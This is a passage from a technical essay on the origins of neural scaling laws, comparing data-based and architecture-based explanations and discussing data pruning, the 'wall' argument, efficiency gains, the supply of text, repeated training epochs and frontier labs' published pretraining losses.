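*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests this by simplifying language in stages. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on text generated from the frequencies of token pairs, on text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers, and on real web text. The parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for the token pairs to 0.55 for the one-layer text and about 0.50 for the two-layer and real text, while the data exponent stayed close to 0.5 throughout. These results support the view that data affects the returns to larger networks. They give much less support to the view that it affects the returns to more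 text, which is what Cagnetta and colleagues' theory covers. The study also found power-law losses for data that contained no power law, which the rival accounts have to explain too.

Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) argue in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that data alone can't explain the power laws, because different architectures trained on the same dataset don't show similar ones. Their evidence mostly concerns power laws in the matrices inside trained networks. Sharma and Kaplan cite a 2020 finding that the exponents of the loss are very similar for transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture. The objection is therefore stronger against the claim that data explains every power law in deep learning than against the claim that data largely sets the exponent of the loss.

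Cagnetta and colleagues write that their work seems to indicate "a fundamental limit" on language models, set only by the statistics of the dataset. But they add that this limit assumes a model can't use a distant token until the correlation between pairs of tokens stands out from the noise. In artificial languages with hierarchical rules, transformers behave as the theory predicts, but convolutional networks, which apply the same operation at every position, can do better. They therefore leave open the possibility that an undiscovered architecture or learning algorithm would have a larger exponent on the same text.

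## Explanations that trace the power law to the network and its training

Since 2025, a group of physicists at MIT has argued that the loss would follow a power law even if nothing in the data did. They trace the power law to three features of current networks and their training. If they are right, part of the slowdown comes from design choices that someone could change.

### Many features in few dimensions

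A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the network's width. This list can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space. The network records that a feature is present by adding an arrow in the direction assigned to that feature. Later layers read the feature by measuring how far the combined arrow extends in that direction. If two features have directions at right angles, the presence of one doesn't affect the reading of the other.

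Three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A fourth must lean toward at least one of them, so if each direction stores a feature, the readings of those two features will mix slightly. But a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to store more features than it has dimensions. Language models almost have to do this, because they represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

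The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. For random directions in m dimensions, the squared overlap averages 1/m. If we rotate the space so that one arrow lies along the first axis, the squared overlap is the square of the other arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's m coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/m. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03, which corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. Arranging the arrows carefully can't make all the overlaps much smaller, because when there are many more arrows than dimensions, at least one pair must have a squared overlap of about 1/m or more.

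### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested whether these overlaps could produce a scaling law. They adapted a small model that Anthropic had built to study superposition. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is active with probability p_i, in which case its number is a random strength between 0 and 2. Otherwise its number is zero. The network squeezes the n numbers into m and then tries to recover them:

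h = Wᵀx

y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row i of the matrix W is the arrow for feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between y and x. The researchers used up to 10,240 features and far fewer dimensions.

They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks parameters toward zero. With enough weight decay, the network did not represent rare features. When they reversed the setting so that it pulled every arrow toward length 1, the network represented all the features.

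Under weak superposition, the network ideally stores the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest. The average squared strength of an active feature is 4/3, so the loss is

L = (4/3) × (the sum of p_i over all i greater than m)

If p_i falls with rank as i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)), by the same integral as in the quantization model. The data therefore determines the exponent. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a power law.

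Under strong superposition, the errors come from interference between features. Suppose that only feature j is active, with strength 1. The reading for feature i should be zero, but it includes the overlap W_i·W_j, which adds (W_i·W_j)² to the squared error. Since squared overlaps are about 1/m, the loss is proportional to 1/m. In the experiments, the loss fell roughly as 1/m whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, an exponential or a straight line. Making more features active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

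When frequencies are very uneven, the exponent depends on the data again. Only about m²/2 arrows can all be nearly at right angles, and the remaining features overlap more. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of roughly the larger of 1 and 2(α−1), so the data matters once α exceeds 1.5. They could explain this rule at its two extremes but could not derive the changeover between them. For tokens in real text, they measured an α close to 1, well inside the range where the exponent stays at 1.

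They then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the final matrix, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as m^2.52, so a loss exponent of 0.35 for parameters implies one of 0.88 for width.

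The overlap measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because random vectors would give the same 1/m scaling. It shows that tokens share dimensions, but not that their interference causes the loss. The loss exponent is a better test, but its value of 0.91 reflects changes in both width and depth, because the wider models were also deeper.

According to one version of premise 5, interpretability can help explain the scaling curve. If interference causes this part of the loss, interpretability has already done so, because superposition is an idea from interpretability research.

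### Why certainty takes so long to learn

A language model converts its scores y_i into probabilities with the softmax function:

q_i = e^(y_i) / (the sum of e^(y_j) over all tokens j)

To be nearly certain of a token, the model must score it much higher than the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that training widens this gap in scores more and more slowly, and that this slowdown produces a power law.

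A case with two candidate tokens shows how. Suppose that one of them is always right and that the network already ranks them correctly. The gap between their scores is βg, where g varies from passage to passage and β is an overall scale that grows during training. The loss on a passage is

ln(1 + e^(−βg))

This is tiny unless g is smaller than about 1/β. If the values of g are spread evenly near zero, the share of passages with such close calls is proportional to 1/β. The average loss is therefore

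L ≈ c/β

Training changes β at a rate proportional to the slope of this curve, which is c/β²:

dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β²

The solution is β³ ∝ τ, which gives

L ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, which the researchers call dynamic time. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much dynamic time. Liu and colleagues reach the same exponent for many tokens with a series expansion from statistical physics. The argument requires no assumption about how often different features occur.

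This explanation requires the right answers to be sharply peaked, and the model's predictions to be fairly peaked but much less so than the answers. The researchers trained one-layer networks to imitate another network's predictions. When the other network's predictions were flat, the loss fell roughly exponentially. The more peaked they were, the closer the loss came to a power law with a fixed exponent near 1/3. The exponent was also 1/3 in runs where the data contained power laws.

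After the researchers subtracted a fitted constant from the loss of each Pythia language model, the loss curves for different sizes coincided and fell with exponents close to 1/3. The OLMo models behaved similarly. The spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, but then stopped growing while the loss kept falling. The researchers suggest that the parameters were by then changing direction rather than size, which their derivation does not cover. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026), by Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, proposes a separate mechanism for the same exponent.

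### Layers that average one another's errors

A transformer of depth ℓ passes each token's list of numbers through ℓ layers, and each layer adds a change to the list. Suppose that all the layers estimate the same quantity, with independent errors of variance s², and that the network averages their estimates. The average then has variance s²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the part of the loss caused by the error in this average falls as 1/ℓ.

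Each layer might instead build more abstract concepts from the output of the last, or the layers might take small steps along a smooth path. If they follow a smooth path, the loss of a fully trained network should typically fall as 1/ℓ³. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tested which description fits by measuring how far each layer turned the tokens' arrows in the Pythia models. In a model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers made similar small changes to 99.6 percent of tokens, whereas simple tokens should stop changing early if layers build up abstractions. In deeper models each change was proportionally smaller. The directions of successive changes were only weakly related, which is evidence against a smooth path.

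The researchers also fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with separate terms for width and depth. The depth exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3, an imprecise estimate that is consistent with averaging. They acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern.

Averaging could happen within groups of layers, with each group doing a different job. Liu and colleagues gave a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the landmark's name, and restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the answer "Seattle". They found an earlier group of layers that retrieves information about the Space Needle and a later group that extracts the city. Within each group, the effect varied from layer to layer, as one would expect if several layers did the same job imperfectly. This standard interpretability experiment gives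 more specific information about the layers than the loss curve could.

### Combining the three mechanisms

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, put the three effects into one formula:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L_0

L_0 is the irreducible loss. They hypothesize that changing the data or the details of the architecture changes the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ but not the exponents. They call this "universality", a term from physics, where very different materials can follow power laws with the same exponents.

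The familiar exponents for parameters, data and compute follow from this formula. Each layer has about 12m² parameters, so N ≈ 12m²ℓ. For a fixed N, the depth is ℓ = N/(12m²), and the loss due to the network's size is

c_m/m + 12c_ℓ·m²/N

At the best width, the slope is zero:

−c_m/m² + 24c_ℓ·m/N = 0

m³ = c_m·N/(24c_ℓ)

The best width and depth therefore both grow as N^(1/3). The width and depth terms then fall as N^(−1/3), with the width term twice as large.

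For data, suppose that every training step uses new text and that the batch size and learning rate are the same for runs of different lengths. Then τ is proportional to D, and the time term becomes c_D/D^(1/3). The result is the Chinchilla formula with both exponents equal to 1/3:

L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) + L_0

Putting α = β = 1/3 into the earlier result for the best split, C^(−αβ/(α+β)), makes the reducible loss fall as C^(−1/6).

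Chinchilla itself, with 80 layers of width 8,192, makes a useful example. The coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to the Chinchilla experiments give

L = 1.785 + 1084/(1.4 × 10¹²)^(1/3) + 381/8192 + 2.98/80

Limited training adds 0.097 to the floor, limited width adds 0.047, and limited depth adds 0.037, bringing the total to 1.966, compared with 1.974 from the corrected two-term fit. The formula also explains why Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly affects its loss. With these coefficients, the best width is about 64 times the depth, but any ratio from about 20 to 180 adds less than 5 percent to the reducible loss.

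### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the coefficients and the floor. The results matched most of the runs well. As a check, they also let the exponents vary:

| Models | Data used | Width | Depth | Parameters | Time or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | – | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pythia | Training curves of 4 models | – | – | – | 0.31 to 0.37 |
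| Chinchilla | 235 runs | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | – | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 runs | – | – | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The time exponent has the strongest evidence of the three. For width and depth, the Pythia fit estimates three numbers from the final losses of only six models, and Liu and Gore call this evidence "less strongly conclusive than the time scaling." The Chinchilla runs cover more shapes, but their fitted width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. In the Farseer models, width and depth always grow together, so their effects can't be separated, and the fitted parameter exponent is about three standard errors below 1/3. Liu and Gore describe these values as broadly consistent with the theory. That is reasonable for a theory of large, well-trained models, but the fits do not rule out other exponents.

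The fitted exponents also depend on which runs are included. Liu and Gore dropped the ten Chinchilla runs trained on the least text and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, because the formula should hold only after enough training. They chose how many to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of the fit. Fits to the Chinchilla experiments have produced data exponents from 0.28 to 0.45, depending on the runs and the fitting method. That range is compatible with a universal exponent of 1/3, but also with many other values.

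### Power laws from data that have none

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* presents the most direct challenge to the data-based theories. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained small transformers on random walks over an Erdős–Rényi graph, which they made by linking randomly chosen pairs of about 8,000 points with about 50,000 lines. Each walk starts at one point and repeatedly follows a randomly chosen line to a neighbor. Each point is a token, and the network has to predict the next point in the walk. The best possible prediction gives equal probability to each of the current point's dozen or so neighbors.

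These sequences contain no power laws. Most points have a similar number of neighbors, so no token is much more common than the rest, and the correlation between two stops fades exponentially with the number of moves between them. Even so, the loss of two-layer transformers fell as a power law with a floor, with an average exponent of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best-fitting exponential curves had a mean squared error more than 6 times as large for parameters and 24 times as large for data.

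Some power law in the amount of data, D, is unsurprising here. A program that only counted the walker's moves would have a reducible loss that shrinks roughly as 1/D, because sampling error shrinks at that rate. But the transformers' exponent was lower than that program's, and sampling error doesn't explain the power law in parameters. The results were similar on a graph whose connections per node followed a power law, with a few highly connected hubs, but the parameter curves fitted a power law slightly worse.

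A power law in the loss therefore doesn't require one in the data, which weakens any argument that infers the cause of a loss curve from its shape. The data-based theories could still be right for language, which does contain power laws that could set its scaling exponents.

Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws could form inside the network during training and then shape the loss. Hodgkinson and colleagues give a mathematical model of how this might happen, in which the internal power laws can come from correlations in the data, the training process or the network's structure, each acting independently. Researchers could look for these internal power laws in the transformers trained on random walks, but they would have to control the training closely because the random-walk results depended on a careful search for good training settings.

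### Changing the data to test the theories

The two families of explanation predict different results when the same networks are trained on data with different statistics. The exponent should change if the data determines it, but only the coefficients and the floor should change if the network and its training determine the exponent.

The toy models of superposition and softmax passed this test within the limits described above. In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for depth. They gave small networks a set of labeled inputs and had them predict the label of a new input. Across datasets, they varied how unevenly the inputs were spread over different directions. They also varied the form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from other tokens, comparing the standard form, which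 uses a softmax, with a simplified "linear" form, which does not.

On an easy task, the networks had to copy the label of the matching example. One layer of softmax attention solved this completely, while the linear networks' depth exponent changed with the data. On a harder task, the networks had to average the labels of the two most similar examples. The linear networks stopped improving after one or two layers, but the softmax networks' reducible loss fell roughly as 1/ℓ on every dataset, with only the coefficient and the floor changing. Peng and colleagues think the softmax networks learn strong and weak patterns together, instead of one after another, because softmax attention can concentrate on the relevant examples.

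The main experiment partly builds in this result. Every softmax layer read the same unchanged examples, and the network in effect averaged the layers' answers, so one would expect the error to shrink as 1/ℓ. The researchers saw similar signs when they let layers build on earlier layers' results, as in a standard transformer. They caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

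Some results on language favor the data-based explanation. In the experiments with simplified language described earlier, Barkeshli and colleagues kept the network design and training settings the same, but the parameter exponent roughly halved as the text became more realistic. All these networks had two layers, so the predicted 1/3 doesn't apply, but if the width exponent were fixed, the parameter exponent should have stayed about the same. A defender of universality could reply that the simpler text was too unpredictable for the theory to apply. The simplest version had an estimated entropy of 5.4 nats per token, compared with 3.2 for real text. The data exponents changed much less, as universality predicts, but they stayed near 0.5 instead of 1/3.

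Cagnetta and colleagues also predicted and measured different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText, both well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that these exponents describe an early stage of training, when predictions are still fairly flat, and that the curves steepen later. The fits also left out the floor, which may have lowered the two exponents by different amounts. Researchers could settle much of this by fitting both curves with a floor and extending them to far more text and longer contexts. If both exponents then approached 1/3, the data would affect only the coefficients and the floor. If the exponents still differed as predicted from the text statistics, the universality hypothesis would be wrong about language.

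## Which parts of the scaling law can be changed

When a model's loss follows L = E + k/C^a, a developer who wants better returns from compute C could try to lower the floor E, raise the exponent a or lower the coefficient k. The developer also needs enough text, because a law in C assumes that the training data can grow along with the network. Premise 3 treats diminishing returns as a real limit, but some of these four factors (the floor, the exponent, the coefficient and the supply of text) are easier to change than others.

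In the earlier example, the lab's model has a loss of 2.000, with a floor of 1.800 and an exponent of 0.178. The table gives the loss the formula predicts as the lab buys more compute, with and without three changes.

| | Current compute | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.000 | 1.933 | 1.888 | 1.858 |
| Floor lower by 0.100 | 1.900 | 1.833 | 1.788 | 1.758 |
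| Exponent twice as large | 2.000 | 1.888 | 1.839 | 1.817 |
| Training recipe ten times as efficient | 1.933 | 1.888 | 1.858 | 1.839 |

The bottom row is the top row moved one column to the left. A more efficient recipe gives the lab a permanent head start, but each further tenfold increase in compute still removes the same share of the reducible loss. A larger exponent gives no benefit at first, matches the better recipe at ten times the starting compute, and gives a lower loss beyond that.

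### The floor depends on the text

A lab can lower the floor by choosing more predictable test text. The floor is 0.69 nats per flip for a record of fair coin flips, however capable the model, and zero for a multiplication table. If the lab replaced half its test text with multiplication tables, its measured loss would probably drop without any improvement in the model.

The floor therefore doesn't limit how intelligent a model can become. A model that reached it would give every continuation exactly the right probability, which can take more skill than writing the text did. Suppose a web page prints a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The person who made the page picked the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. But the product comes first on the page, so the model has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder.

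The floor limits how much a model can learn by predicting that particular text. A model at the floor for web pages collected before 2023 could learn nothing more from predicting them, but it wouldn't know the results of experiments that nobody had run. Other training signals, such as reinforcement learning, don't have this floor.

### Pruning the data to raise the exponent

The best-known attempt to escape the power law is to choose training examples instead of taking them at random. To see why this might work, suppose a learner has to find a cutoff between 0 and 1 from random numbers labeled "above" or "below". After n examples, the gap between the closest numbers on either side of the cutoff is roughly 1/n. A new example helps only if it falls inside this gap, so most don't help. If the learner could always get an example from the middle of the gap, each label would halve it, and after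 n examples the gap would be 2^(−n). Ten examples chosen this way would locate the cutoff about as precisely as a thousand random ones.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for the perceptron, a simple network that separates two classes with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random inputs, and another, the student, learns from the labels. With random examples, the student's error falls as 1/n. To prune the data, the researchers briefly train a probe perceptron, use it to estimate how close each example lies to the boundary, and keep the closest ones, which are the hardest to classify.

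If a filter keeps a fixed share of a growing pool of examples, the error drops quickly at first and then goes back to falling as 1/n, where n is the number of examples kept. The filter therefore lowers the power law's coefficient but doesn't change its exponent. To keep beating the power law, the filter has to keep a smaller share as the pool grows. Each kept example then still provides about one nat of information about the decision boundary, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

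This requires an almost perfect ranking. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24 percent of a large pool brings no further benefit, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46 percent. Once pruning reaches the limit, the power law returns. When the pool is small, keeping the easy examples works better than keeping the hardest, because the student first needs to learn roughly where the boundary lies.

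The exponential curve also counts only the examples kept after pruning. In the cutoff case, a learner that picks from a pool needs about a thousand numbers in the pool to get a gap of 0.001. Pruning saves training compute, but someone still has to collect the data, so it doesn't help a developer who is short of text.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers, the error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger datasets more aggressively. A network pretrained on other images did as well after fine-tuning on 10 percent of CIFAR-10 as on all of it. On ImageNet, most of the ten ranking methods they compared performed poorly, and the best let them discard about 20 percent of the images without losing accuracy. That saving is useful but far from exponential scaling. They suggest that ImageNet leaves less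 to prune because its creators had already filtered out uninformative images.

The theory requires aggressive pruning, but the follow-up paper *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reports that most methods that keep only the highest-scoring examples do worse than random selection when they keep 30 percent of the data or less. It concludes that such methods can't beat the power law.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered and unfiltered text for training language models. They sampled about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text as needed, and measured the loss on three cleaner collections. The unfiltered text gave the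 worst results with little compute, but the best results with models of 330 million parameters or more and enough training. A model of that size even benefited from extra documents whose words the researchers had put in random order.

Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with one of the filters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extended the trend to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl. They predict that training on the unfiltered archive would start to outperform training on the filtered text at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs they cite. That figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates across a factor of 24,000 in the amount of text. The direction of the trend is more relevant to whether filtering changes the exponent. If filtering gave a larger exponent, its advantage would grow with compute, but the advantage shrank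 and then reversed.

Filtering probably does worse because it leaves less text, so training has to repeat it more often. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that higher-quality text consistently gives a lower loss at the same amount of repetition.

All this roughly fits the universality hypothesis, which predicts that changing the data alters only the coefficients. The prediction doesn't cover a selection rule that gets stricter as the pool grows, because the data then changes along the curve. Liu and Gore also think quite different exponents may be possible, and cite preliminary evidence. But the mechanisms they describe depend on the softmax and on the peaked distributions of text, and they think neither is likely to change.

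### The "wall" argument

If the exponent stays where it is, some people conclude that language models are close to the end of the road. The physicists Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, make the strongest claim of this kind, which is that scaling cannot make these models reliable enough for science. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In the 2020 laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the exponents are 0.1 or less.
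2. If the loss measures error, cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. With the compute exponent of 0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times.
3. Monte Carlo simulation, which physicists already regard as slow, has an exponent of 1/2 and needs only 100 times the resources.
4. The small exponents are no accident. A network learns by turning well-behaved inputs into outputs with "fat tails", in which extreme values are fairly common, and averages over such outputs settle down very slowly.

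Coveney and Succi define a wall as the point where extra resources make a model worse, but they concede that the exponents are "wall-free, for now". "Wall" is therefore an overstatement, since their argument is about the resources that further improvement requires.

Step 2 leaves out the floor (the irreducible loss), as does Ord's factor of a million, and cutting a loss of 2.0 tenfold would put it far below that floor. Cutting only the reducible loss tenfold takes about 415,000 times the compute, using the corrected Chinchilla exponent. That is still far worse than Monte Carlo, so the complaint holds, though the number is much smaller.

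Step 2 also equates loss with error, which the physicists themselves doubt. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric" and grant that many mispredicted words do no harm. Answers can also become more reliable while the loss stays the same. Suppose a model writes a correct program 74 percent of the time, and a reliable test rejects the wrong ones. If attempts were independent, five in a row would fail only 0.1 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may fail at some problems every time, and many scientific questions have no quick test. But where a test exists, errors can fall exponentially with the number of attempts. Coveney and Succi write approvingly of systems in which a language model proposes ideas and other components check them.

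The fat-tail mechanism is a conjecture. They report no measurement of such tails in a language model that would explain its exponent, and their illustration contains an error. For a fat-tailed distribution cut off at 100, they calculate that the uncertainty is 100 times larger than usual, which would require 10,000 times as many samples. By their own definition, they should have taken a fourth root, which makes the uncertainty about 3 times larger and the number of samples about 10 times larger.

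They recommend more "insight and understanding", by which they mean understanding of the scientific problem the model is supposed to solve, such as the physics of a fluid. The phrase can sound like support for interpretability, but someone could accept their whole argument and still see no reason to study the inside of a network.

### Lower coefficients work like extra compute

Suppose a new training recipe reaches any given loss with 1/m of the compute. Training with C operations then gives the result that mC operations used to give:

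L = E + k/(mC)^a = E + (k/m^a)/C^a

An m-fold gain in efficiency divides the coefficient by m^a, where a is the exponent, and leaves the floor and the exponent unchanged. With an exponent of 0.178, a tenfold gain lowers the coefficient by 34 percent.

If universality holds, the coefficients are the main thing left to improve. In Liu and Gore's formula, halving the data coefficient has the same effect as using eight times the compute. They give the example of Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting the parameters, which seems to speed up training by a constant factor while leaving the exponent about the same. They also think that tuning the learning rate and batch size may be among the easiest ways to lower the data coefficient.

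Better chips and software also let a lab do more with the same budget, without changing the scaling law's coefficient or exponent. Lu treats compute, C, as an abstract amount of work and asks how much time and electricity that work takes. Over ten years, a lab with a constant yearly power budget would accumulate 11 times its initial compute if efficiency stayed constant, and 90 times if efficiency doubled every two years. With an exponent of 0.178, the reducible loss would fall by 35 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second.

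It is hard to estimate how fast recipes improve. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared the performance of 231 models with their dates and training compute. Ord's essay for Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that matches the threefold yearly gain mentioned earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three well-known estimates agree on a halving time of six to eight months, but argues that the agreement means little, because two of them concern training and the third, by Gundlach and colleagues, concerns the cost of running finished models. That cost has fallen mostly through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a better one.

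An experiment in September 2026 separated the effect of better data from the effect of better models. The researchers took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the datasets ranged from pages linked by Reddit users to a heavily filtered collection from the whole web. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and dataset, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations each. Losses on different datasets aren't comparable, so they measured how much compute each combination needed to reach a given average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

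At 10¹⁹ operations, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the change in recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The measured combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with about 44-fold if the two gains multiplied. The gains evidently overlap when measured in compute, although they roughly added up in benchmark scores.

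The small scale of the experiment limits what it shows about large models. Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs. Many inventions of the period were designed to keep huge networks stable or to handle long texts, so they help small runs little. Mohri and colleagues found that filtering, by contrast, matters most for small models. Both biases make data look more important relative to recipes than it may be at the frontier. The researchers also didn't test synthetic text, which AI companies now use widely.

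Researchers could also miss a change in the exponent if they only do small runs. If the exponent doubles, as in one row of the table, the lab with ten times its current compute does as well as it otherwise would with a hundred times, which looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency. With a hundred times its current compute, the gain looks hundredfold. An efficiency gain that keeps growing with scale is therefore a sign of a better exponent, and anyone who measures it at a single small budget will underestimate it.

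### How much text there is

The remaining constraint is the supply of text. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues (2024) that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would use about 41 trillion tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

The compute-optimal number of tokens grows only as the square root of compute, so a single pass over the whole internet would provide enough tokens for a run with 24 to 150 times as much compute. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports it has since 2020, developers would reach that scale in two to three years.

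That date depends on how developers train their models and filter their data. They often train smaller models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. Mohri and colleagues take a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would already need about 224 trillion tokens. Filtering also shrinks the supply, and one widely used filter leaves only 3.8 trillion of Common Crawl's 240 trillion tokens.

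### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on it for more than one complete pass, or epoch. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, and some developers now plan for this. The model described in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), for instance, had a first training stage of four epochs over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that repeating a carefully filtered German dataset worked better than training on fresh but unselected text, even well past four epochs.

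Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated training text relative to fresh text. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each run with one epoch on the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. Tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones, and their value declined in later epochs. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300.

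Compared with fresh text, the extra loss from repetition followed a simple formula:

ΔL = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The loss is measured in bits per byte of text. For a model with 300 million parameters that trains for four epochs on 6 billion tokens, z is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.003. With only 0.6 billion tokens, z is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.031, about 12 times as large. Repetition therefore adds little to the loss until text is scarce relative to the model's size. This is also why larger models tolerate fewer epochs on the same amount of text.

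In Liu and Gore's theory, the number of tokens matters only because each training step normally uses new text. They conclude that the number of steps limits pretraining, and that developers could lower the loss further by reusing a dataset once it is large and varied enough.

Chai and Xiong's results support this for the first few epochs but contradict it after that. With 0.5 billion tokens of text, their fitted formulas predict the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. With 1 billion tokens, the best choice is 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond those points, more compute raises the loss, however one divides it between model size and epochs. More training steps therefore help only while there is enough unique text for the model's size.

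But this limit also depends on the training recipe, which Chai and Xiong kept the same throughout. They list regularization (methods that discourage memorizing), ensembling (combining several models) and data augmentation (altering the repeated text) as ways to change the lowest loss reachable with a fixed body of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim et al., 2025), one of the studies they cite for this, examines how to get the most from limited text when compute is unlimited. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches than usual work better on repeated text. Smaller batches give more training steps from the same number of tokens, so this result fits the step-limited view better.

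If about five epochs remained useful at the frontier, developers could train models with five times the parameters on five times the tokens. That would use 25 times as much compute as a single pass, which is equivalent to two more years of growth at the recent rate. The estimate extrapolates from models with fewer than a billion parameters to models with tens of trillions, and it leaves out synthetic text. It also assumes that developers still want to use their compute to lower pretraining loss.

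## Pretraining loss and reinforcement learning in frontier models since 2022

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether the leading labs were still lowering their pretraining loss, because the labs kept the numbers secret. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which notes that labs rarely share such data. Both were writing about whether labs should agree to limit their loss.

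### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI measures each model's log-perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The two oldest values below come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and the rest come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

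| OpenAI model | Year | Loss on held-out code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model | 2026 | 0.732 |

OpenAI published losses for 13 models. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to these losses, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up is roughly 4 to 10 times.

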